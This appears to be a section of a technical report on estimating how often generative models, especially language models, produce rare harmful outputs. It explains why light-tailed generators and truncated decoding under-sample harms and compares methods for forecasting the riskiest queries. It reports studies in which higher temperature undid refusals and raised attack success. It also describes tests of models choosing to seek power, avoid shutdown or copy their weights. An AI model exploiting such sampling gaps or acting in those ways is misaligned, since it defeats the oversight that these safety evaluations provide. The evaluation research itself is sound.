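Rare harmful outputs can be separate from normal ones instead of lying at the far end of a smooth tail. A system might behave normally except once in a million outputs, when it does something completely different, with nothing in between. Suppose the harmful outputs form a cluster B, a distance w separates B from all normal outputs, and the generator gives B the correct probability q = 10⁻⁶.

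Let A be the set of noise vectors that the generator maps into B. Its Gaussian measure is q. Moving the noise by less than w/L moves the output by less than w, so every noise vector within w/L of A produces an output that is either in B or in the gap around it. By the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, enlarging A by w/L gives a set of measure at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(q) + w/L). Subtracting the cluster itself leaves

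mass in the gap ≥ Φ(Φ⁻¹(q) + w/L) − q.

Salmona and colleagues prove the same inequality for any set of outputs. When the gap is L wide, the right-hand side is Φ(−4.75 + 1) − 10⁻⁶, or about 9 × 10⁻⁵. The generator must therefore produce about 86 intermediate outputs, which never occur in reality, for every harmful one.

| Gap width divided by L | Smallest possible mass in the gap |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 9.5 in a million |
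| 1 | 86 in a million |
| 2 | 0.29% |
| 3 | 4.0% |
| 4 | 23% |

A generator that puts a quarter of its outputs in an impossible region is clearly broken, and training would push those outputs out. Without raising L, it can do that only by shrinking the cluster. Even when the gap has width L and the misplaced mass is too small to notice, leaving the cluster out gives a better fit.

The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to any one set of outputs. A generator that gives the cluster its correct probability is at least 8.6 × 10⁻⁵ from the true distribution, because of the mass it must put in the gap. A generator that reproduced normal outputs perfectly and omitted the cluster would be only 10⁻⁶ away. If such a generator is possible, the closest generator is also at most 10⁻⁶ away, so it puts at most 10⁻⁶ of its mass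 in the gap. The inequality then limits its cluster to 4.5 × 10⁻⁹, so it understates the probability of harm by a factor of more than 200.

Tam and colleagues again do not need a global L. They show that the slope, integrated over the noise that maps into the gap, must be at least w times φ(Φ⁻¹(q)), where φ is the standard normal density. For q = 10⁻⁶, this bound is about 5 × 10⁻⁶·w. Dividing it by the gap's probability mass gives the minimum average slope there, which is about 5w if the gap holds a millionth of the mass and about 5,000w if it holds a billionth. A generator can therefore reproduce a rare cluster with very few outputs in the gap, provided that it switches very abruptly between normal and harmful behaviour.

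Clusters with soft edges also need large slopes. Salmona and colleagues consider a mixture of two Gaussian clusters with the same standard deviation σ. If the clusters are equally large and their centres are 10σ apart, L must be at least 268,000σ. Their bound is much weaker when one cluster is rare. For a share of one in a million, it requires only 3.3σ, because it cuts the distribution halfway between the two centres. If we instead cut where the density is lowest, about 6.4σ from the centre of the large cluster, the same argument gives about 4,500σ. A rare cluster is easier to produce than an equally large one, but it still needs a steeper slope than a smooth generator can have.

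In Salmona and colleagues' experiments on one-dimensional and image data, GANs and variational autoencoders had difficulty with well-separated clusters, while diffusion models produced them correctly, even though the diffusion model's network had a fairly small Lipschitz constant. The sampler applies that network many times, so the whole chain can be much steeper than one step. Salmona and colleagues' theorem covers clusters of any size, but success with common clusters doesn't show that a diffusion model would learn a cluster that makes up a millionth of the data.

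### Distances that guarantee a usable rate

A generator can fit the real distribution well and still have a large error, so it matters which measure of fit the developer reports. Suppose a generator gives some harm a probability of one in a billion, and a developer has proved that the real distribution is within 0.001 of the generator's. For each of five measures, the table shows the highest real rate that this bound allows. Each limit is exact because some distribution at that distance reaches it.

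| Measure of distance, equal to 0.001 | Highest possible real rate |
|---|---|
| Total variation | 1 in 1,000 |
| KL divergence | 1 in 10,500 |
| Rényi divergence of order 2 | 1 in a million |
| Rényi divergence of order 10 | 5 in a billion |
| Logarithm of the largest density ratio | 1.001 in a billion |

We cannot use total variation distance to bound an event's rate below the distance itself, because that much probability could move to any event. Bounding a rate at one in a million would require a distance below one in a million.

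The KL divergence is the average, over real outputs, of the logarithm of the ratio of the real density to the generator's. It is the natural measure for many models because maximum likelihood training minimises it, but an error confined to rare outputs hardly affects it. If a harm has a real rate of one in a million and the generator produces it at a rate of one in a billion, with everything else correct, the divergence is 0.000006.

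The Rényi divergence of order α averages the density ratio raised to the power α, with the average taken over the generator's outputs:

D_α = log(average of (real density / generator density)^α) / (α − 1).

Larger orders α give more weight to outputs that the generator makes too rare. As α approaches 1, the formula becomes the KL divergence, and as α grows, it approaches the logarithm of the largest ratio.

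For the rescaled Student t against the Gaussian, the KL divergence is only 0.195, but every Rényi divergence of order α above 1 is infinite, because the average contains exp((α − 1)x²/2), which grows faster than any power of x. The KL value still allows a real rate of up to 1.3% for severities above 6, which the generator produces about once in a billion draws. The actual rate under the Student t is 0.095%.

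Dupuis, Katsoulakis and colleagues (2018), in *Sensitivity Analysis for Rare Events based on Rényi Divergence*, turn these quantities into limits on rare-event probabilities. In the notation used here, their upper bound is

real rate ≤ (average of ratio^α)^(1/α) × (generator's rate)^(1 − 1/α), for every α > 1.

They divide the divergence by a further α, so their values differ from those in the table. With α = 2, the bound shrinks only like the square root of the generator's rate, so a millionfold drop in that rate lowers the bound by a factor of a thousand. They also show that their bound falls below 100% only if the KL divergence is less than the logarithm of one over the generator's rate. For a rate of one in a billion, that threshold is 20.7, so "informative" is a very low standard here.

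Letting α go to infinity gives the condition that does guarantee safety. If the real density is nowhere more than C times the generator's, then

real rate ≤ C × generator's rate

for every event, however rare. Dupuis and colleagues regard this as a much cruder bound than their optimised one. It needs much more information, but the factor C stays the same as events become rarer. It also combines easily with the rule of three. If n samples contain no harm, the generator's rate is at most 3/n with 95% confidence, so the real rate is at most 3C/n. With C = 10, certifying a rate of one in a million takes 30 million clean samples instead of three million.

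The condition is one-sided, and it needs to hold only for harmful outputs. A generator that makes harm too common satisfies it easily but causes false alarms. The ratio of the Student t density to the Gaussian density grows without limit and is already about 77,000 at severity 6. If some physical limit kept severities below 6, a valid C would exist, but it would be too large to be useful. Testers also can't establish C by sampling alone, because it has to hold in the region where they have no real data. They need to know something about how the two distributions arise.

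Other popular measures limit the tail no better than KL. Birghila, Aigner and Engelke (2021), in *Distributionally robust tail bounds based on Wasserstein distance and f-divergence*, calculate the heaviest tail within a given distance of a power-law model. The ordinary Wasserstein distance multiplies the probability moved by how far it moves. A distance of δ always allows the probability of exceeding a large severity x to be about δ/x, whatever the tail of the original model, because moving a probability of δ/x from near zero to x gives a distance of only about δ. With δ = 0.001, a severity of at least 1,000 could occur once in a million outputs even if the model made it far rarer.

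For some divergences, they find that the worst-case probability of exceeding a severity level does not fall to zero as the level rises. One is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far two distributions lie from their average. In their scaling (twice the usual one), a value of 0.001 allows about 0.14% of real outputs to exceed any given severity level, however high.

### Allowing for a wrong tail model

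A statistician who doubts a fitted tail can take the worst case over all distributions near it. Blanchet and Murthy (2016), in *On distributionally robust extreme value analysis*, do this for the extreme value fits described in the previous section. They fit a distribution to block maxima, choose an order α for the Rényi distance, and estimate from the data how far the real distribution is from the fit. They then report the highest severity level that any distribution within that distance allows.

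For annual maximum rainfall over 48 years at a site in south-west England, the ordinary fit put the 100-year level at 98.6 mm, with a margin of 17.7 mm. Fitting exceedances instead gave 106.3 mm, with a margin of 40.7 mm. The worst case with α = 2 was about 132 mm, which is above both estimates but still reasonable for design.

The choice of α matters more than the size of the neighbourhood. If the fitted tail index is ξ, the worst-case index for α above 1 is

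ξα/(α − 1).

With α = 2 the worst case has twice the fitted index, and with α = 5 it has 1.25 times the fitted index. The distance δ doesn't appear in the formula, so it affects how much probability reaches the tail but not the tail's eventual shape. If the fitted ξ is zero, the worst case also has ξ = 0. But with α = 1, which is KL divergence, any neighbourhood around a light-tailed Gumbel model, however small, has a worst-case tail with ξ = 1.

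If the generator is light-tailed and the true distribution is a power law, neighbourhoods with α above 1 exclude the true distribution, no matter how large they are. The KL neighbourhood (α = 1) includes it, but also includes tails so heavy that they have no mean. Blanchet and Murthy suggest α = 1 when an expert believes that financial returns are heavy-tailed although the model is Gaussian, and they accept that the estimates may be pessimistic. In either case, the size of the neighbourhood has to come from real data, because the generator's own samples can't show how far it is from reality.

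Their method also helps when the data contain a gap. They drew 2,000 values from a power-law distribution with exponent 1.1 and added 50 to every value above 5, so that nothing fell between 5 and 55. The one-in-1,000 level of this distribution is about 584. For most block sizes, the standard method's 95% confidence interval lay far below that level, and fitting exceedances above a threshold was also unstable. The worst-case estimate was above the true level for every block size, though often by a wide margin, and they had to assume a finite mean to get it. The gap was also easy to find, because 17% of the values lay beyond it. If only one value in a million lay beyond the gap, 2,000 draws would almost certainly include none of them.

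An upper bound described as worst-case can still be lower than the true probability. *Tail Analysis without Parametric Models* showed how loose a bound can become under weak assumptions, but a tighter method can err in the opposite direction. *A Distributionally Robust Optimization Framework for Extreme Event Estimation* (2023) includes a test on gamma-distributed data where the true probability of landing in a narrow interval was exactly 0.005. When the interval began at the 90th percentile, the upper bound averaged 0.00464 and was at least as high as the true value in only 65% of trials. When the interval began at the 95th percentile, the bound averaged 0.00582 and was high enough in about 90% of trials.

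### Fitting a tail to the generator's own samples

Fitting a generalised Pareto distribution to the highest samples from a generator and extrapolating does not recover the tail of the real data. Extreme value theory describes the distribution that produced the sample, so the estimated ξ converges on the generator's tail index. Drawing a very large number of samples will make the fit look excellent, but it will still be a fit to the generator's tail. In the Real-NVP test by Jaini and colleagues, the coefficient fitted to the generated points matched the coefficient of the Gaussian noise, not that of the data.

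As the previous section showed, a fit to the top 5% of a very large Gaussian sample gives a negative ξ and rules out severities above about 5.6. In the Gaussian and Student-t example, real severities exceed 5.6 about once in 860 outputs, or more than a million times in a billion. More samples from the generator would bring the estimate of ξ closer to zero, the correct value for the generator, but the value for real severities is 1/3.

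One exception is the Lipschitz generator described in the section on generative models, which follows the power law 1/s up to severity 10,000 and then continues in a straight line. A fit to 10,000 of its samples would mostly use severities from the correct part, so it would give a ξ close to 1 and extrapolate better than the generator does. Drawing a billion samples and fitting only the highest would make the estimate worse, because those samples come from the straight part. The useful information in such a fit comes from the generator's real training data, and the tester could have fitted the tail to those data directly.

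Averaging over several versions of a generator reduces noise but leaves this error in place. Zhao, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Diachronic Sample Integration*, pool samples from checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at different stages of training. Apart from ordinary sampling noise, their squared error is proportional to

b² + σ²/K,

where b is the error that all the checkpoints share, σ is the size of the fluctuations between them and K is the effective number of independent checkpoints. If the correlation between checkpoints halves with each step, ten of them count as only about 3.8. Pooling substantially reduced the error of financial risk estimates on synthetic series and high-frequency trading data, so fluctuations clearly matter at the levels they studied. Further out, b takes over. The pooled exceedance probability is the average of the checkpoints' probabilities, and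 if every checkpoint is a Lipschitz function of Gaussian noise, the average can't exceed the highest of their limits.

A better approach takes the tail from real observations and leaves the rest to the generator. Gupta and Deo split each extreme observation into its size and its direction. An ordinary generative model learns the directions, which lie in a bounded region and so have no tail to miss. For heavy-tailed data, the size comes from an explicit power law that starts at a threshold u, with

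P(size > r, given size > u) = (u/r)^s,

where s = 1/ξ. Their accuracy guarantee, described in the previous section, also assumes that both s and the distribution of directions are correct. The method can fail if the decay in some direction keeps oscillating.

The Student-t example has only one direction, so the splice is easy to check. Real severities exceed 2.62 once in 100 outputs, and s is 3. The spliced tail therefore gives a probability of exceeding 6 of 0.01 × (2.62/6)³, or 0.083%, compared with the true 0.095%. The Gaussian generator was wrong by a factor of almost a million. Estimating s as 2.5 or 3.5 instead of 3 would change the result to 0.13% or 0.055%, which is still usable. At severity 100, where the true rate is 0.21 in a million, the same errors in s would produce estimates of 1.1 and 0.03 in a million.

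## Where language models depart from the theorem

The shortfalls in the previous section come from generators whose output severity is a Lipschitz function of Gaussian noise. A language model can run on Gaussian noise, but the severity of its text is not a Lipschitz function of that noise, so the theorem doesn't limit how often the model produces a harmful answer. Language models can still under-sample rare harms, most directly because of the settings that control how they choose each word.

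### From noise to text

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it calculates a score z(v) for every token v in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities:

π(v) = e^(z(v)) / (sum of e^(z(w)) over all tokens w).

The software then draws a token at random. Aboulalaâ (2026), in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, compares this to throwing a dart at a line of length 1, divided into one piece per token, each as long as that token's probability. The dart's position is a uniform random number, and the software picks the token whose piece the dart hits. Another method adds independent Gumbel noise to every token's score and picks the token with the highest total, which gives exactly the same probabilities.

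Applying Φ to a standard normal number Z produces a uniform one, so a 500-token answer is a fixed function of 500 standard normal numbers. This function is a step function. If two tokens have probabilities 0.6 and 0.4, the choice switches at Z = 0.2533, so moving Z from 0.253 to 0.254 replaces one token with the other. Each later token depends on the earlier ones, so the rest of the answer can change too. If the two answers differ in severity, severity jumps between noise values that can be arbitrarily close together, so no finite L satisfies the Lipschitz condition.

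### Attention is a smaller obstacle

Language models also contain a component, attention, that is not Lipschitz. It updates the numbers that represent each token by taking a weighted average over the other tokens. *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih, 2020) proves that standard attention has no finite Lipschitz constant when its inputs are unbounded.

In the simplest case of their proof, each of N tokens is a single number, and attention replaces x_i with an average of all the numbers x_j, using weights proportional to exp(a·x_i·x_j). If x_i is zero, every weight is 1/N. The slope of the average with respect to x_i is then

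a·V + 1/N,

where V is the variance of the N numbers. Spreading the other numbers out makes V, and therefore the slope, as large as we like. For example, take a = 1 and the inputs 0, 100 and −100. The slope is about 6,667, and moving the first input from 0 to 0.01 moves its output from 0 to 57.5.

Dot-product attention is not Lipschitz on unbounded inputs, but this has little effect on the tail because it is Lipschitz on bounded inputs. *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) points out that a language model's possible inputs are bounded because there are finitely many of them. The Lipschitz constant can still be large, because the known bounds on it grow with the length of the text and the size of the inputs, according to *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026).

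Some image generators feed Gaussian noise directly into attention, so their inputs are unbounded. But attention takes a weighted average, which can't be larger than the largest number in it, so its output grows at most linearly with its input. By the argument Jaini and colleagues used for flows, the output still has a light tail. Only the bound that doesn't depend on the number of inputs no longer holds.

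### Yes-or-no harms

The scorer can break the Lipschitz condition even when the generator satisfies it. If a judge labels each output harmful or harmless, a small change in the output can make the score jump from 0 to 1.

Scores between 0 and 1 are sub-Gaussian whatever the generator, so we can learn almost nothing about rare events from this property. Hoeffding's inequality implies that the probability of such a score exceeding its mean by at least t is no more than exp(−2t²). Since t can't be more than 1, this bound never falls below 13.5%.

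A light tail does not by itself determine how likely harmful outputs are. Let Z be a standard normal variable, which has one of the lightest tails in common use, and call an output harmful when Z is above c. The probability of harm is one in 100 if c is 2.33, one in 1,000 if c is 3.09 and one in a million if c is 4.75. Other values of c can give any probability between 0 and 1.

Suppose that real severity exceeds s with probability 1/s, and that "harmful" means a severity above a million. The real rate of harm is then one in a million, and a Gaussian generator with its cut-off at 4.75 reproduces it. The generator under-samples the harm by a factor of 3.5 if training puts the cut-off at 5 instead, and over-samples it by a factor of 3.3 if the cut-off is 4.5. A light tail alone therefore doesn't prove that an evaluation under-samples a fixed harmful event. The same is true with several grades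 of harm, because each grade can have its own cut-off.

The tail matters again when severity is a smooth quantity and testers consider several thresholds. As the previous section showed, a generator with a constant slope can match a power law at one threshold and still be far off at the others.

### How decoding settings remove outputs

Decoding settings change the token probabilities before the random draw. Sampling at temperature T raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to 1. A temperature below 1 shifts probability from unlikely tokens to likely ones. At temperature zero, also called greedy decoding, the model always picks the most probable token.

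Two other common settings give some tokens a probability of exactly zero. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most probable tokens. Top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of most probable tokens whose total probability reaches p. Both then rescale the probabilities of the tokens they keep.

Suppose a model receives a harmful request and can start its answer with one of four tokens: "Sorry" (probability 0.90), "I" (0.06), "This" (0.039) or "Sure" (0.001). Only "Sure" leads to a harmful answer.

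| Decoding setting | Probability of "Sure" |
|---|---|
| Temperature 2 | 1 in 45 |
| Temperature 1.5 | 1 in 121 |
| Temperature 1 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Temperature 0.7 | 1 in 17,000 |
| Temperature 0.5 | 1 in 815,000 |
| Greedy | 0 |
| Temperature 1, top-k with k = 3 | 0 |
| Temperature 1, top-p with p = 0.95 | 0 |

With p = 0.95, the first two tokens have a total probability of 0.96, so top-p removes both "This" and "Sure". Top-p can remove fairly common tokens as well as rare ones. *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing* (2022) uses the prompt "My name" as an example. GPT-2 assigns "is" a probability of 0.96 after this prompt, so top-p with p = 0.95 removes every other continuation, including sensible ones such as "was".

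Truncation is a common default. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (Howard, Su and colleagues, 2026) lists the settings that developers ship or recommend for several open-weight models. Qwen2.5 uses p = 0.8 and k = 20, the Gemma 4 models use p = 0.95 and k = 64, and Llama 3.1 uses p = 0.9.

Drawing more samples from a truncated model can't produce an output whose probability truncation has set to zero. It only lowers the rule-of-three limit on the truncated model's rate, even though the untruncated model in the example starts its answer with "Sure" once in 1,000 tries. The density-ratio condition from the previous section also fails, because no finite C makes C times zero as large as the untruncated model's probability.

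None of this is an error if users get the same settings as the testers, since the harm is then impossible for both. The estimate is too low when the testers' settings are stricter than the users'. This can easily happen with open-weight models, because anyone who runs one can choose the temperature and turn off truncation.

Truncation also has a larger effect on longer answers. *Efficient Test-Time Inference via Deterministic Exploration of Truncated Decoding Trees* (2026) explains that an answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so removing any one of its tokens makes the whole answer impossible. If implausible tokens have a total probability of 3% at each step, as Aboulalaâ supposes, the full model would write a 500-token answer without any of them only about once in 4 million tries. A sampler that removes those tokens can produce only that small share, by probability,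 of the full model's answers. Most of the missing answers probably differ from the remaining ones in harmless ways, so the harm rate doesn't have to change by a similar factor.

Lowering the temperature suppresses rare tokens most. Going from T = 1 to T = 0.7 makes a token that is a tenth as likely as the top token 2.7 times rarer relative to it, and a token that is a millionth as likely about 370 times rarer. Measurements on common harms may therefore understate the effect of temperature on rare ones.

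The model itself can also narrow the range of outputs. *The Alignment Tax* (2026) reports an experiment that drew ten answers to each of 200 questions from Qwen3-14B and grouped similar answers together. The average number of groups was 3.58 at temperature 1, 3.40 with truncation at p = 0.9, and 2.96 at temperature 0.7. The answers were already quite similar without truncation, which the paper attributes to the distribution the model learned.

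### Measured effects on harmful answers

Howard and colleagues measured how often random sampling undoes a refusal. They gave seven open-weight models 2,650 prompts. For each model, they selected the prompts it refused under greedy decoding and sampled ten responses to each at temperatures of 1, 1.5 and 2. At temperature 1, between 3% and 17% of the refused prompts, depending on the model, produced at least one coherent response that was not a refusal. At temperature 2, the range was 15% to 38%.

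A greedy evaluation would have counted all of these prompts as refusals. Some of them were harmless, so a sample that answers instead of refusing is not necessarily harmful. Where a model's greedy answer was neither a refusal nor harmful, only 0.7% to 1.4% of the samples at temperature 2 were harmful.

Other experiments also found more harmful answers at higher temperatures. In *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026), attacks on two safety-trained models succeeded more often as temperature, p or k increased. Temperature had the largest effect, and on one of the two test sets attack success rose sharply once temperature passed 0.8. *Risk-Adjusted Harm Scoring for Automated Red Teaming for LLMs in Financial Services* (2026) compared temperatures of 0, 0.5 and 1. For most models, a higher temperature made attacks succeed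 more often and made the harmful answers more severe, because they were more specific. The size of the effect varied widely between models.

The evidence is mixed. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, tested four models on 876 harmful prompts with truncation turned off, using five random seeds at each of four temperatures. The share of prompts whose label changed between seeds rose from 7.8% at temperature 0 to 19.4% at temperature 1. Yet the models complied least often at temperature 1, in 3.0% of answers. Larsen suggests that some high-temperature answers may have been too incoherent to count as compliance.

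*Code Red!* (2025) describes a search for harmful settings in ten models. An optimiser adjusted the temperature, top-p, top-k and repetition penalty, and the share of harmful answers changed little. The search took only ten steps per model, so it could have missed a narrow range of dangerous settings.

Some labels in Larsen's study changed even at temperature 0, where the answers should be identical. Qwen 2.5 gave exactly the same text all five times for only 17.6% of prompts. Larsen attributes this mainly to rounding differences in the hardware's arithmetic, and also found that the automated judge sometimes labelled identical answers differently. The worked example's assumption that greedy decoding gives a single fixed answer is therefore not quite true in practice.

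### Prompts made from Gaussian noise

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) introduces RARETRAP, an evaluation method that estimates how often random prompts make a model behave in an extreme way. The method does start from Gaussian noise, but it uses the noise to write the prompts.

RARETRAP builds its prompts from the embeddings of a "surrogate" language model. An embedding is the list of numbers that represents a token inside a model. The surrogate can be the model under test or a different one, such as the small Qwen3-0.6B. To make a prompt, the method draws a vector z of 200 independent standard normal numbers and calculates a point for each of 40 positions:

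e_ℓ = μ + C^(1/2)·Q·R_ℓ·z, for ℓ = 1 to 40.

Here μ and C are the mean and covariance of the surrogate's token embeddings. Q is a random matrix that places the 200 numbers in the larger embedding space, and R_ℓ is a random rotation for position ℓ. The method draws Q and the rotations once and keeps them fixed. It replaces each point e_ℓ with the nearest token, joins the 40 tokens into text and sends it to the model under test.

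The vector e_ℓ is a linear function of z and therefore Lipschitz, but the mapping from e_ℓ to the nearest token is discontinuous. As a one-dimensional example, suppose the tokens are at −1, 0 and 3 and the point is drawn from a standard normal distribution. The boundaries between tokens are at −0.5 and 1.5, which gives the tokens probabilities of 31%, 62% and 7%. Moving the last token from 3 to 10 moves its boundary to 5 and lowers its probability to 1 in 3.5 million. The noise is the same in both cases, so the positions of the tokens determine which ones are rare.

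In the full method, the values of z that lead to a given sequence of 40 tokens form a convex region with flat sides. The probability of the sequence is the Gaussian measure of that region. Different sequences can decode to the same text, so a prompt's probability is the sum of the probabilities of all the sequences that decode to it. A sequence whose region is empty has probability zero, like a truncated answer.

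Eshra and colleagues measured two behaviours: writing an answer of at least 20,000 tokens (with a cut-off just above that length) and scoring at least 0.99 for repetition on a scale from 0 to 1. They used greedy decoding for the open-weight models, so all the randomness came from the prompts. If fewer than a tenth of the first 200 prompts triggered the behaviour, they split the rare event into less rare stages, using up to 3,700 prompts in total.

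The table gives the estimated probability of a 20,000-token answer for five of the ten open-weight models.

| Model under test | Prompts from its own embeddings | Prompts from Qwen3-0.6B |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-reasoning | 100% | 100% |
| Nemotron-Nano-9B-v2 | 54.5% | 0.93% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 30.5% | 1.8% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 | 1.9% | 9.0% |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.33% | 0.39% |

Phi-4-reasoning reached the limit on all 200 prompts in both tests, so Gaussian noise doesn't make an extreme response rare. Changing the surrogate changed Nemotron's probability by a factor of almost 60 and moved Mistral's in the opposite direction.

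In a further test, Eshra and colleagues kept the same 100 draws of z and changed only the map, replacing it with a plain random projection that ignores the mean and covariance of the embeddings. Nemotron's median answer length fell from the maximum to 592 tokens. For another model, OLMo-3-7B, the median rose from 70 to 125 tokens.

RARETRAP also works on models available only through an interface. With prompts from Qwen3-0.6B, the estimated probability of a 20,000-token response was 1.3% for GPT-5.4 and about 1 in 3,000 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 at high reasoning effort. The provider's safety filter blocked 73% of the initial prompts for Claude. These tests used the providers' default sampling, so the results partly reflect randomness in the answers.

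In four comparisons, the average RARETRAP estimate fell within the 95% confidence interval from direct sampling. Eshra and colleagues do not claim the same accuracy for much rarer events. Single estimates can also be noisy. For Nemotron with prompts from Qwen3-0.6B, the estimated probability that an answer reaches a given length rose from 0.93% at 20,000 tokens to 1.5% at 100,000. For a fixed prompt distribution, the true probability can't rise with length, so differences of this size may not be meaningful.

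The prompts are short strings of characters from mixed scripts, with no clear request. Few users write anything similar, and Eshra and colleagues describe their probabilities as "controlled reference measures, not as estimates of deployment prevalence". The measures are most useful for comparing models on the same prompts. Of the two newest open-weight models, Qwen3.8-27B was more likely than Nemotron-3.5-Lightning to write 20,000-token answers under two different surrogates, by a factor of 55 with one and 13 with the other. Even the relative risk of two models therefore depends on the prompts, and multiplying either model's probability by its number of user queries would not forecast real incidents.

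## Measured tails of language model behaviour

The error from using a light-tailed generator depends on the tail of the real outputs. Several groups have measured tails in language models, but for different quantities: the chance that a query produces a harmful answer, the score that a classifier or reward model gives a text, and the number of attempts needed to break a refusal. The results don't show a common tail shape, partly because the shape depends on the scale of measurement.

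### Forecasting the riskiest query

Jones and colleagues use a small set of test queries to forecast the riskiest query in a much larger deployment. A single output either shows a behaviour or doesn't, but a query's elicitation probability p is a continuous number, so it is informative even if every sampled output was harmless. They convert it into a score,

ψ = −log(−log p),

using natural logarithms. The score is −2.2 for p = 0.0001, 0.37 for p = 0.5 and 4.6 for p = 0.99. It has no upper limit, so any forecast of ψ converts back into a probability below 1.

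Let S(ψ) be the share of queries that score above ψ. The method assumes that at high scores

log S(ψ) = aψ + b,

where a is negative. This is an exponential tail, with tail index zero. Jones and colleagues fit the line by least squares to the ten highest scores in the test set. According to Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, a plot in the original paper implies that the i-th highest of m scores counts as having a share i/(m + 1) of queries above it.

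If Q(n) is the score that one query in n exceeds, then S(Q(n)) = 1/n, so

log(1/n) = aQ(n) + b, which gives Q(n) = −(log n + b)/a.

(Jones and colleagues mistakenly print the last expression with −b instead of +b.) In terms of probabilities, −log p is proportional to n^(1/a), so each tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies −log p by the same factor, which is below 1.

Suppose testers measure p for 1,000 queries, so that the ten highest scores cover roughly the top 1% to the top 0.1%. If p is 0.0001 at the top 1% and 0.001 at the top 0.1%, −log p falls from 9.21 to 6.91. It is therefore multiplied by 6.91/9.21 = 0.75 for each tenfold increase in rarity. The top one in a million is three tenfold steps rarer than the top 0.1%, so −log p is 6.91 × 0.75³ = 2.9 and p is about 0.05. For the top one in a billion, p is about 0.29. Here a is −8.0 and b is −22.4, and the misprinted formula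 would give the one-in-a-million query a probability of 0.99.

The forecast is sensitive to the highest scores. If the line passed through only these two points, halving the probability at the top 0.1% to 0.0005 would lower the one-in-a-million forecast to 0.014, and doubling it to 0.002 would raise the forecast to 0.15. Fitting the line to ten points reduces this sensitivity but does not remove it.

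The reason for expecting a straight line is fairly weak. Extreme value theory allows three types of limit, and Jones and colleagues choose the Gumbel type by analogy with training, where the logarithm of a model's loss falls roughly linearly with the logarithm of computing power. They expect a similar line here because searching through more queries for the riskiest one is also a kind of optimisation. The case for the method therefore depends on how well its forecasts match the data.

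### How accurate the forecasts were

For the main test, a language model wrote 100,000 queries for each of 19 kinds of dangerous information. Jones and colleagues calculated the probability that each of several Claude models would give one particular harmful answer. They made forecasts from samples of 100 to 1,000 queries and checked them against separate sets of 10,000 to 90,000.

They forecast three quantities. The worst-query risk is the highest elicitation probability among the n deployed queries. The behaviour frequency is the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds a threshold, such as 0.5. The aggregate risk is the chance of at least one harmful output when the model answers each query once. It can be high even if no query is especially dangerous. For example, 20,000 queries that each have an elicitation probability of 0.0001 give an aggregate risk of 86%.

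Jones and colleagues ran a second test, on misaligned actions. They generated about 100,000 system prompts (the standing instructions that a developer gives a model) and asked multiple-choice questions in which one answer was to seek power, avoid being shut down or copy the model's weights elsewhere. Here p is the probability that the model chooses that answer.

The comparison method fits a Gaussian to all the test scores, using only their mean and standard deviation. The table gives average errors in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means a factor of 10.

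| Forecast | Line through the ten highest scores | Gaussian fitted to all scores |
|---|---|---|
| Worst query, harmful answer | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Behaviour frequency, harmful answer | 0.8 | 3.3 to 4.0 |
| Aggregate risk, harmful answer | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Worst query, misaligned action | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Behaviour frequency, misaligned action | 1.0 | 4.1 |

For harmful answers, the line underestimated the worst query in 34% of cases and the Gaussian in 72%. The line's average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 50. Most of its forecasts were within a factor of 10, so a minority must have been very far off.

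Both methods assume a Gumbel-type tail, because a Gaussian's maxima also have a Gumbel limit. The improvement therefore comes from fitting the highest scores directly, not from choosing a better class of limit. The Gaussian fit determines the tail from the mean and standard deviation of all the scores, most of which come from ordinary queries that may provide little information about dangerous ones.

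This also explains why the methods differ most on behaviour frequency. In the example above, suppose a method estimates the one-in-a-million score 0.29 too low. It then estimates the worst query's probability as 0.02 instead of 0.05, which is too low by a factor of 2.6. The same error makes the behaviour frequency wrong by a factor of ten, because the share of queries above a given score changes tenfold when the score moves by 0.29.

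The line has to be fitted to enough data to reach the tail. With 100 test queries and 10,000 deployed ones, its average error for the worst query was 2.15, slightly higher than the Gaussian's 2.10. With 1,000 test queries, its error fell to 1.29, while the Gaussian's barely changed. The two methods also performed about equally well when Jones and colleagues combined the misaligned-action questions into random groups of ten.

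Most of these tests use the probability of one exact answer, because a model can calculate it without generating any text, but real harm can be worded in many ways. In a smaller test, Jones and colleagues drew 100 to 500 answers per query from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked whether they contained a key piece of information. The forecast's average error for the worst query was 0.17, compared with 0.47 for assuming that the worst test query would remain the worst. Sampling at this scale cannot measure very small values of p, and *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) suggests basing the forecast on more precise estimates from rare-event methods.

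None of the forecasts covered more than three orders of magnitude, and the test and deployment queries always came from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues expect the method to extend to billions of queries, but they have not tested it at that scale.

### When the line fails

Schwarzer and Niekum tested the same method on real user prompts. They took prompts marked as toxic from WildChat, a collection of conversations with ChatGPT, and based their forecasts on the probability that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models, which had between 270 million and 32 billion parameters. In one example, chosen to illustrate a large error, a forecast from 250 prompts to a deployment of 2,050, about eight times as many, was too low by a factor of about 60.

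They divide the error into three parts. The first is noise in the highest test scores, which biases forecasts slightly upward. The regression treats the highest of 1,000 scores as a one-in-1,001 event, but its average rarity on the regression's logarithmic scale is about one in 1,800. Scores therefore seem to rise faster with rarity than they do. This bias is consistent with Jones and colleagues' result that about two thirds of their worst-query forecasts were not underestimates.

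The second part comes from curvature. A straight line overestimates the extremes if the tail of ψ is lighter than exponential and underestimates them if it is heavier. The third part arises when deployment contains a rare kind of input that the test set lacks. The highest test scores then come only from common inputs, so the forecast can be far too low.

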